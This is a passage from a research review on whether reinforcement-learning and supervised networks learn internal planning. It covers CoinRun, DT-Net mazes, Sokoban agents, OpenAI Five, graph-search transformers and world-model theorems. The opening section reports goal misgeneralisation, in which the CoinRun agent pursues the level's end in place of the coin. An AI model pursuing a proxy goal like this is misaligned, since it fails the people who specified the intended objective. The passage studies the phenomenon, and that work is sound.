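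The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end, so nothing in training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

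Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation, and they don't claim that these agents are planners with a mistaken objective. An agent could run to the right and jump whenever an obstacle is near without representing anything beyond its next move. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation is also purely behavioural. The test is whether the agent's path is more probable on the assumption that it pursues some reward than on the assumption that it follows a mechanical rule. An agent that only reacted to its surroundings would pass this test if its reactions led it to the same square from every starting point.

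Two of their results bear on planning. In a game called Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that correctly predicted where its moves would lead would not do this. This agent seems simply to be drawn to keys, although a planner that mistook the display for part of the maze could make the same error.

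The other result concerns the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the agent had been searching for states that its critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back. This is evidence against search guided by the critic, but the agent could still be searching with some other measure of success, and nobody looked for one.

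### Maze networks that fill in dead ends

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two maze networks that other groups had built. These networks are not agents. They learned by supervised learning, from pictures of mazes paired with pictures of the correct path, so producing a route is exactly what training asked of them. The open question is how they do it. Both apply the same block of layers again and again:

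$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d),$$

where d is the picture of the maze and u_j the network's state after j passes. Extra passes play the same role as thinking steps.

DT-Net and PI-Net were both trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. DT-Net, a recurrent network, solved all 100 test mazes of 99×99 squares, which have 121 times the area, when run for 3,000 passes. PI-Net is designed to run until further passes change nothing, and its accuracy declined on mazes larger than 59×59. DT-Net extrapolates far better than the Sokoban network, which failed in zigzag corridors at sizes of 16×16 and above.

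However, the earlier studies had varied only the size of the mazes. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end and there were no loops. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Loops reduced it much further, and running the network for longer didn't help.

Dead-end filling, which keeps blocking dead ends as the hypothetical maze agent described at the start does, leaves every loop intact because no square on a loop is a dead end. DT-Net also draws the whole loop as part of its answer. Over 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. This is unusually direct evidence that the network does *not* compare routes, since it keeps both routes around a loop when it should choose the shorter one.

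DT-Net's behavior doesn't fully match dead-end filling, which would have solved the mazes with the unfamiliar kind of start, where DT-Net often failed. DT-Net could also reach the same answers as dead-end filling by different steps, although *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* concluded that a network of this type does use that method.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some with loops. Randomly opening 1% of the walls in the training mazes made the networks much more accurate across the test mazes. But as the share of open walls in training rose, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those they had trained on. The researchers also could no longer match the networks' output to any known algorithm. This counts against the expectation that more varied training leads to a more general procedure. One possible reason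 is that dead-end filling is very easy to learn, whereas finding the shortest path through a maze with loops requires comparing path lengths. A network that doesn't learn to do this may instead learn approximations that work only on small mazes.

### New maps in every episode

The mouse and DT-Net see the whole maze at once. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020), Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues gave agents a harder problem, in which they first had to discover the map. In one game, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid of symbols and sees only the symbol it is standing on and the one it has to reach. The layout is new in every episode, and whenever the agent reaches its goal, it gets a new one. A good agent should explore once and then take the shortest route to each new goal.

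Agents of existing designs, some of them with a memory for past events, did not learn this. They explored efficiently while looking for a goal, but did no better than an agent that forgot the map each time the goal changed. Ritter and colleagues suspected that these agents could store the map but couldn't compute enough with it. They therefore designed the *Episodic Planning Network*, which works as follows:

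1. It stores every move as a record of where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up.
2. It attaches the current goal to each record.
3. An attention module compares all the records with one another and updates them. It repeats this several times with the same weights.
4. Only then does the network add the agent's present position and choose an action.

The researchers also trained agents to navigate city neighbourhoods using street-level photographs. In neighbourhoods from a part of Paris the agents had never visited, the new agent reached 28.7 goals per episode. Agents with a memory but no planning module reached at most 14.5, and a plain LSTM reached 10.0. In the last third of each episode, after most of the exploring was over, the new agent achieved 88% of the score of a program that always took the shortest route.

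To see what the module computes, Ritter and colleagues froze a trained agent and replaced its final part with a decoder, which they trained to predict the number of steps from each place to the goal. After one pass through the module, the decoder was accurate mainly for places near the goal. Each further pass made it accurate for places farther away, and this continued beyond the four passes the agent had used in training. This resembles value iteration, the classical method that the VIN network in the Sokoban comparison is designed to imitate. The result is a map of distances rather than a list of moves, but an agent can follow a shortest route by always stepping to the neighbouring place closest to the goal.

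This is good evidence of planning, but nobody edited the distances to see whether the agent would change its route. The decoder was also a nonlinear network that could do some of the computation itself, although that would not explain why its accuracy grew with the number of passes.

The comparison between agents is more useful for judging the effect of varied training. All of them trained on the same changing maps by model-free reinforcement learning, but only those with the planning module learned to use what they had found while exploring. Varied training was therefore not enough to produce planning in the other designs. This conclusion is based only on behaviour, because the researchers did not examine the other agents' activations. But there is little reason to suspect hidden planning in an agent that keeps failing to use a map it has just explored.

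Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built even more of the planning into their agent. It trained on four-by-four mazes with 270 million possible configurations. At each step it could either move or use a learned model of the maze to imagine up to eight moves, which took less time than moving. After training, it chose to imagine on about 30% of steps, and more often when it was far from the goal, where human players also thought for longer. The Sokoban agents learn how to plan with a fixed amount of computation per step, whereas the designers of this agent supplied the planning method and it learned only when to use it.

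### Rewards that change from moment to moment

The most useful controlled comparison comes from neuroscience. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning to train recurrent networks to output the best next move in three tasks. The goal stayed fixed in one task and moved during the trial in another. In the third, called the *reward landscape*, every location had a different random reward between −1 and 1 at every moment, so a network could sometimes collect more reward overall by passing up a reward now to be in a better location later.

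Networks trained on the reward landscape represented their whole future path. Linear decoders could predict from the networks' activations where the agent would be one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Jensen and colleagues tested each decoder on starting locations it had not trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which paths usually begin at each location. As the agent moved, the plan shifted with it, so the location represented as three steps ahead was next represented as two steps ahead.

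Networks trained with a static or moving goal did not reliably form such plans. They solved their own tasks but failed on the reward landscape, whereas networks trained on the landscape could solve all three tasks. Training penalised large weights and activations, and the simpler tasks can be solved with smaller ones. A network that can solve its task without an explicit plan may therefore never develop one.

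Jensen and colleagues had predicted how such a network might work. Let x_δ(i) be how strongly the network represents being at location i in δ steps, and R_δ(i) the reward there at that time. Let P_δ(i) be the total activity, one step earlier in the plan, of all the locations from which the agent can move to i. Let N_δ(i) be the total activity, one step later, of all the locations it can move to from i. In their model, the activity settles where

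$$x_\delta(i) \propto P_\delta(i)\, N_\delta(i)\, \exp\big(\beta R_\delta(i)\big),$$

with β setting how much rewards count. A location becomes part of the plan if it offers a high reward at that moment, if the agent can reach it from the location planned for the step before, and if it leads on to the one planned for the step after. A large reward that the agent can't reach in time is multiplied by something close to zero and drops out.

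The trained networks matched this model closely. The connections between their representations of consecutive steps correlated at 0.91 with the layout of the maze they had trained in, compared with 0.72 for other layouts. In a maze with two good paths, the network settled on the better one when left alone. Weak stimulation had no effect, but when the researchers strongly stimulated one location on the other path, the network represented that entire path. It returned to the better path when they stopped.

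This mechanism is closer to the strict definition of search than the known mechanism in the Sokoban network. The Sokoban network mainly detects whether a route is open and tends to pick the first to connect, while this network favours the path with more reward. Networks given a new maze in every trial did nearly as well as those trained in a single maze, because the input for each wall suppressed planned moves through it. The networks trained in a single maze also formed plans, so planning did not require new layouts.

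There are two reasons for caution. First, the training targets were optimal moves, so these networks, like Leela's, learned from the results of planning and not from reward alone. Second, the researchers showed the rewards only before the agent started to move, so the network had to rely on memory. It could simply remember a static goal, but when rewards change over time, a path takes much less memory than a separate reward for every place and moment. The need to remember may therefore have contributed to the explicit plans, along with the changing rewards.

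### Forecasts or plans in OpenAI Five?

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The map is always the same, and the variety came from self-play. The system used five LSTMs, one for each character, and learned without a model of the game. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games in a public online event, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

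Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict future events from the LSTMs' memory. They gave an event T steps away the label γ^T, with γ = 1 − 1/900, so an attack one minute (about 450 steps) away would have a label of about 0.61, and one in the distant future a label near zero. The predictions became more accurate and reached further ahead as OpenAI Five trained for longer. In a match against the world champions, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In another, they predicted an attack on a tower but stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower.

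Raiman and colleagues take these results as evidence that the system plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. That may be true, but an experienced spectator could make many of the same predictions from the players' positions, and the researchers report no control decoder trained on the raw observations. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy team would destroy. Those attacks are not part of the system's own plan, so some of the decoded information must be a forecast of the game. Separating forecasts from plans would require editing the memory and checking whether the team attacked a different tower, which the study did not do.

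### When does failing to find a plan count?

The table sets out how closely researchers looked for a plan in each network.

| Network | What varied in training | How researchers looked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | 100,000 mazes | patched and edited the goal channels | goal found, planning not tested |
| CoinRun agent | 100,000 levels, coin always at the end | behaviour and the critic's estimates | not tested |
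| DT-Net (supervised) | 50,000 small mazes without loops | compared its output with an algorithm's | finds routes, does not compare them |
| Episodic Planning Network | new map every episode | decoded distances, no edits | planning found, with a module built for it |
| Same task, no planning module | new map every episode | behaviour only | planning not found |
| Reward-landscape network (supervised) | new rewards every trial | decoders, weights, stimulation | planning found |
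| Static- or moving-goal network (supervised) | simpler rewards | the same kind of decoders | explicit plan not reliably found |
| OpenAI Five | opponents, on one map | nonlinear decoders, no edits | future events readable, planning not established |

The studies of the mouse and the CoinRun agent reported no plan, but this is almost no evidence against one, since their methods could not have revealed it. The negative result for the static- and moving-goal networks is much stronger evidence, because the same method found plans in similar networks. The static- and moving-goal networks might still hold a plan in a form that these decoders can't read.

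Work on the Sokoban agent shows that this possibility is realistic. When Du and Chung had AI research systems re-examine the agent, the systems that started with unsuitable probes found almost nothing about how the plan develops or whether it drives the agent's moves. Even the best system missed that the agent plans from both ends of a route. In Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues found little until they changed the label their probes were trained to predict.

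A decoder can also make the opposite mistake and supply a plan that the network doesn't have. If it produces a route one move at a time, it can predict each move from the ones before, since a path that has gone right twice will often go right again. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a language model that navigates generated grids of size 7 to 15, therefore uses a decoder that has to output all the moves at once from a fixed set of activations. The study also reads the activations before and after the model's written reasoning, which helps to distinguish plans the model already had from plans it worked out in writing.

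## Which properties of the training environments plausibly mattered?

Ritter and colleagues trained several agents on a new map in every episode, and the agents without a planning module showed no sign of planning. Varied training alone therefore can't explain planning where it does appear. The table compares six of the networks on other properties that may have contributed.

| Property | Sokoban DRC | Leela | First XLand agent | Maze mouse | Episodic Planning Network | Reward-landscape network |
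|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct levels | 900,000 | no levels, positions from self-play | about 700,000 games | 100,000 mazes | new map every episode | new rewards every trial |
| Irreversible mistakes | yes | yes | no inescapable places | no | no | missed rewards are lost |
| Solution length | median 30 steps | tested on lines of 3 to 7 moves | episodes of 900 steps | depends on the maze | a few steps per goal in the grid game | several steps |
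| Full view of the state | yes | yes | no, camera image | yes | no, current place and goal | rewards shown only beforehand |
| Local, deterministic rules | yes | deterministic, but pieces move far | no, simulated 3D world | yes | yes | yes |
| Changing goals | only the targets' positions | no | yes | only the cheese's position | yes, within an episode | yes, at every moment |
| Targets made by search or planning | no | yes | no | no | no | yes, optimal moves |
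| Network design | recurrent grid | transformer, one token per square | LSTM, then goal attention | convolutional, no memory | memory with a planning module | recurrent |
| Evidence for planning | strong, plan read and edited | good for look-ahead, incomplete for a plan | not tested | not tested | good, but no edits | strong, plan read and stimulated |

The evidence of planning is strongest for the Sokoban DRC and the reward-landscape network. Both were trained in environments where an agent can make mistakes it can't undo, unlike the mouse's mazes. The table only suggests that such mistakes matter, because no two columns differ in just one row. The last row also partly reflects how closely researchers looked, since probing the mouse for a route might reveal that it plans. Experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed are more informative, though few of them looked for plans.

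### Training on fewer levels

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of level variety in Sokoban most directly. They trained a DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on all 900,000 unfiltered levels, 10,000 of them, or 1,000, then tested every agent on the same new levels. The *generalisation gap* is the percentage of training levels an agent solves minus the percentage of test levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

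Agents trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on a large set did. In a billion steps, an agent would play each of the 1,000 levels more than 8,000 times, which is enough to memorise solutions, but an agent that learns from reward has to find a solution before it can memorise it. Guez and colleagues believe that a large set of levels provides a natural curriculum, in which the agent makes progress on easier levels and then moves on to harder ones.

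This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the 1,000 levels were a random sample, they contained about the same proportion of easy levels as the full set, so the difference would have to come from what the agent learned from the easy ones. An agent can memorise routes through a few easy levels, but those routes won't help it with harder levels. Thousands of easy levels are more likely to teach it skills it can also use on harder ones.

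Guez and colleagues also trained the two networks by supervised learning to imitate an expert, so that the networks didn't have to find solutions themselves. When trained on small sets of levels, both networks now had similar training errors, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels. The researchers found much the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning on sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels of Boxworld, a game in which the agent opens coloured boxes with matching keys.

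All these experiments measured how many levels the agents solved, not whether they planned. An agent trained on 10,000 levels might generalise because it plans or because it has learned reactions that work in most levels. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues found plans in agents trained on the full 900,000 levels, so their results don't show whether plans disappear when agents train on fewer levels. According to the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, plans should weaken. Researchers could test this by probing the agents trained on 10,000 and 1,000 levels, but they would also need to compare agents with similar solve rates, because a poor plan might only mean that the agent had learned little overall.

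### Can variety change what kind of algorithm a network learns?

There is clear evidence outside planning that it can. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a simple prediction problem. The network is given up to 16 examples, each a list of eight numbers x with a result y. Each result is y = w·x plus noise, where w is a hidden list of eight numbers that is the same for all the examples. The network has to predict the result for a new x without any change to its weights.

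The researchers varied the number of rules M in the training data but kept the total number of training sequences the same. A network could solve the problem by memorising all M rules and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, it could use *ridge regression*, a standard method that estimates the rule directly from the examples. Memorising gives the best possible score on the training rules but does badly on new ones when M is small. Ridge regression works for any rule.

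With up to about 64 rules, the transformers behaved as if they had memorised them. With many more rules, they increasingly behaved like ridge regression and could solve new tasks, even though memorising would still have scored better in training. Showing the transformers more examples of the same rules made them rely more on memorisation below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (roughly 16,000 and 33,000), and moved them closer to ridge regression above it.

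A similar dividing line may exist in Sokoban, where an agent could store reactions to particular levels or learn a procedure that works in any level, but the numbers won't apply there. Ridge regression is not planning, and the regression networks learned from correct answers instead of reward. Most importantly, Raventós and colleagues could calculate exactly what each method would predict and compare the network with both. The same comparison isn't possible in Sokoban, because an agent could generalise in many ways that involve no plan.

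The effect of network size also differs between the two studies. Adding layers or widening them raised the number of rules at which the transformers switched methods, probably because a larger network can memorise more. In Sokoban, the larger DRC generalised better from few levels, possibly because DRC(3,3) does much more computation per move than DRC(1,1) but has only modestly more weights. The larger network may therefore improve more at working out solutions than at storing them.

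Penalising large weights lowered the number of rules needed for the switch, which fits the simplicity argument of Hubinger and colleagues. In the reward-landscape study, however, a similar penalty probably discouraged explicit plans on the simpler tasks. The same pressure can therefore favour a general method on varied tasks and a shortcut on simple ones.

### Which levels the agent sees

The number of levels may matter less than what they contain. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested this by training the same small transformer on each of three kinds of graph. A graph here is a set of points joined by one-way links. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers generated new examples throughout training, 883 million in total, so every network saw a large number of different examples.

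They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps one must follow from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The three training distributions were:

- *naïve*, which joined points at random and usually produced a lookahead of one or two;
- *star*, in which several chains of equal length led outwards from the start and the goal lay at the end of one;
- *balanced*, in which every lookahead up to a maximum was equally common and the researchers had removed clues that would allow shortcuts.

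The network trained on naïve graphs did badly on problems with a lookahead of five, although its training data included some. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. Only the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph. When its training data was limited to lookaheads of 12 or less, it could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

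Saparov and colleagues also found that a successful network stored, for each point in the graph, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets. If B was in A's set and C was in B's, the next layer could add C to A's set, so the distance covered can double with every layer. The researchers call this search, but it would not meet the stricter definition of Taufeeque and colleagues because it computes what is reachable without giving values to competing plans.

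This is a controlled comparison, because the network and the number of examples stayed the same and only the distribution changed. It shows that random generation can produce endless new levels that a network can mostly solve with shortcuts. But the training used correct answers, and even the balanced distribution did not always work. The task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding weights did not solve the problem.

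The Sokoban generator may have avoided the weakness of the naïve graphs. It keeps the positions that score highest for distance and switching between boxes, which favours levels where pushing the nearest box straight to a target is less likely to work. That could have encouraged planning, but nobody appears to have compared this generator with one that skips the selection. By contrast, filling in dead ends was enough to solve the loop-free mazes that Knutson and colleagues studied.

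### Permanent mistakes and difficult levels

In Sokoban, an agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner can no longer solve the level, whereas an agent in an ordinary maze can turn back. Thinking ahead therefore helps more in Sokoban, at least before certain pushes. The DRC's behaviour fits this idea, since it often paces early in a level and plays better after a pause. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) also paces, but thinking steps removed only about 60% of its cycles at the start of levels, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3), so more of DRC(1,1)'s pacing may be accidental.

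Extra thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions or tempting early pushes, which suggests that an agent needs its plan most where learned reactions are likely to fail. If nearly all training levels were easy, an agent might earn almost as much reward by reacting well as by planning, so training would do little to favor planning.

These observations show when a trained agent benefits from more computation, but not that permanent mistakes caused it to learn planning in the first place. A cleaner test would be to train the same DRC on the same levels in a version of Sokoban where the player can also pull boxes. Most mistakes would then only waste time. If the agent developed an equally good plan, irreversibility would matter less than it seems.

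The Episodic Planning Network gives some reason to expect that outcome. It learned to compute distances in environments without permanent traps, where a wrong turn only delayed the next reward. Limited time may be enough to make planning useful. But the network has a built-in planning module, so it may have needed less pressure from the environment to learn to plan.

Difficulty is easier to vary than irreversibility. The DRC(3,3) that Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels solved more new medium levels than the one that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on unfiltered levels, though their separate training setups may explain part of the difference. Neither group reported whether agents trained on medium levels have longer or more accurate plans.

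### Local rules on a visible board

Sokoban's rules suit a convolutional network unusually well. What happens on a square depends on the squares around it, and the rules are the same everywhere on the board. The cells of a DRC work the same way, so a small set of weights that extends a route by one square can work at any position in any level. Bush and colleagues had this in mind when they chose to look for plans square by square.

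They also found that the agent could plan in situations it had never met in training. In some examples, the board had extra boxes or no player. In others, walls appeared or disappeared during the episode, and the decoded plan changed accordingly. A network that applies local rules would apply them to these new boards too, but one that had memorised whole layouts would be unlikely to plan on them.

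A network can learn much faster when its design suits the game's rules. Guez and colleagues trained agents on a simpler game than Sokoban, in which the agent had to reach a goal among obstacles on a 32×32 grid. VIN, whose design imitates value iteration and suits finding a route for one moving object, solved 80% of levels after one million steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 30% and a plain convolutional network 3%. After ten million steps, the other networks had largely caught up, with VIN at 97%, DRC(3,3) at 99% and the convolutional network at 90%. In Sokoban, where boxes block each other, VIN solved the fewest levels of all the networks compared.

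Chess shows that the rules don't have to be local on the board. A rook can cross the whole board in one move, but attention can connect any two squares directly, and Leela's designers gave the network the squares each piece could reach. In both chess and Sokoban, one step of the network can follow one move in the game. The first XLand agent, with its moving camera and flat memory, lacks this advantage.

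Predictable rules probably help as well, since a long plan is of little use if random events soon disrupt it. In Sokoban, a probe could predict most box moves 50 steps ahead. In Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues could best read the agent's path over about 16 steps. The ghosts may be one reason, since in the version Guez and colleagues used, each ghost has a 5% chance of not moving at each step. But the two games differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

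Local, visible rules also make plans easier for researchers to find. In Sokoban, researchers knew where on the board to look and could label every square. Bush and colleagues point out that information is unlikely to be laid out this way in, for example, a network of fully connected layers that controls a simulated robot. Researchers may therefore have found plans in environments with local rules partly because the available methods work there.

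### Learning from the results of a search

Leela's network may look ahead because it was trained to predict the visit counts of a search that does. That search often gives most of its visits to a sacrifice only because of the moves that follow, so working out some of those moves helps the network predict the visits from the position alone. Training could thus have compressed a planner's results into the network, which then did not have to learn from wins and losses that looking ahead is useful.

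The search looks at one continuation after another and may examine hundreds of positions. The network has only 15 layers, so to compress the search it had to learn a different way of reaching similar answers. The search explains why look-ahead would lower the training loss, but not how the network looks ahead.

Training targets produced by search are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to learn to plan. The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone and still developed plans. Jensen and colleagues trained all their networks on optimal moves, but those with a static or moving goal did not reliably form explicit plans. A network can imitate a planner without planning if the planner's moves are easy to predict in some other way.

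For chess, the missing experiment is to train two copies of the same transformer on the same positions, one with targets from the search and the other with only the results of games. If both looked ahead equally well, the game itself would be the more likely cause, but if only the first did, the search targets would be more likely. The second copy would probably play worse, so researchers would again have to compare networks of similar strength.

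### How much did the network design contribute?

A sceptic could argue that the environments mattered little and that the DRC learned to plan because its design makes planning easy. Nobody programmed it to plan, but few networks could be better suited to building a route across a board.

Comparisons between networks trained on the same levels can test parts of this argument. The smaller study by Bush and colleagues of two other DRCs, each trained for 100 million steps, is useful here:

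| Network | Layers | Ticks per move | New levels solved | Extra medium levels solved after five thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Both networks had readable plans, and editing those plans could steer both networks, so a plan requires neither repeated ticks nor a stack of layers. The ResNet results suggest that memory isn't necessary either, though the causal evidence there is weaker. DRC(1,9) had a plan but gained almost nothing from a pause, perhaps because its nine ticks already do most of what one layer can do.

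Other details of the design seem to matter even less. Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM units with a simpler gated unit that has half as many weights, and the agent did almost as well. But training became unstable without any gates.

Every Sokoban network in which researchers have found a plan has activations arranged in a grid like the board. This arrangement could be necessary for learning to plan in Sokoban, or only for learning to do so within the available training time. It could also just make the plan detectable with probes. The existing comparisons can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody has looked equally hard for plans in a network without a grid.

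Comparing networks trained on the same levels cannot show what the levels contributed, however many networks are compared. Nor can an experiment isolate the network's contribution if it varies the levels but uses only one network. Guez and colleagues varied both in their training-set experiment, and the two factors interacted. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) generalised well and DRC(1,1) did not. How much variety an agent needs depends on its network, so there may be no single answer to whether the variety of levels or the network's design was responsible for good generalisation.

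The same experiment with probes would come closest to answering the question. It would need at least one network with a grid and one without, each trained separately on few levels and on many. Bush and colleagues leave open how much the environment and the architecture each contributed, and whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Are generated levels or a wide range of tasks necessary?

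Chess networks learned look-ahead without a level generator, but self-play still supplied an enormous number of different positions. In the reward-landscape study, some networks formed plans while training in a single maze, but the rewards changed in every trial. All the networks with good evidence of planning were trained on new problems throughout, though not always on new maps. None of these studies shows what would happen without new problems.

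We don't yet know whether the very wide range of tasks in XLand is sufficient for internal planning, because nobody has looked for a plan in its agents. Even if researchers found a clear plan in the first agent, there would be other possible explanations, such as its goal-attention module or the selection of training tasks by difficulty. To isolate the effect of the range of tasks, they would have to train the same agent on narrow and wide sets of tasks and compare its plans as well as its scores.

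### A world model is not yet a plan

A theorem about what capable agents must know, whatever their design, appears to avoid these problems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This *world model* is an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

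Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the fridge", or a choice between such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but its probability of achieving a goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that a robot on a slippery floor succeeds in stepping forward 80% of the time, and we want to find this number without looking inside the robot. We could proceed as follows:

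1. Tell the robot that it will attempt the step 100 times.
2. Let its first action decide which of two outcomes it is aiming for, such as "at most 70 successes" or "more than 70 successes".
3. Repeat this with other numbers in place of 70.
4. Find the number at which the robot switches from one outcome to the other.

A competent robot should choose "more than 70" but "at most 90", and it should switch near 80. Its choices therefore reveal the probability, even if nobody ever watches it take the step. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

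$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.19 for n = 11 to 0.06 for n = 101, so an agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can extract a model from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate outcomes. These results give some theoretical support to the idea that long tasks matter.

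They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply neatly to the Sokoban agents. It assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, but a Sokoban box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. It also concerns agents that can be given many different goals, while the DRC has only one, putting boxes on targets. XLand agents can be given many goals, but they see only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents with a limited view and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extended theorem also needs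 a much smaller set of goals. Applying it to an XLand agent would still require showing that the agent performs close to optimally on goals of this kind.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that a network may be able to predict the future even if its tasks don't require it to. The paper proves that an agent must have predictive internal states if its average performance on certain families of prediction tasks is close enough to the best possible. This result depends on the task distribution giving enough weight to tasks where a wrong prediction clearly leads to a worse choice. It agrees with the graph experiments, in which networks learned little from problems they could solve by shortcuts.

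But Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem's conditions. One could extract a world model from the table with the right queries, even though it would never compute a future move.

The reverse inference is also unsafe, because an agent may know how its environment works and still choose badly. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore uses behaviour to certify only some parts of an agent's model. Poor performance could come from a mistake in the agent's model or in its planning. Researchers could separate the two in the Sokoban network by examining the weights, because the kernels hold part of a world model and the network plans by applying them repeatedly.
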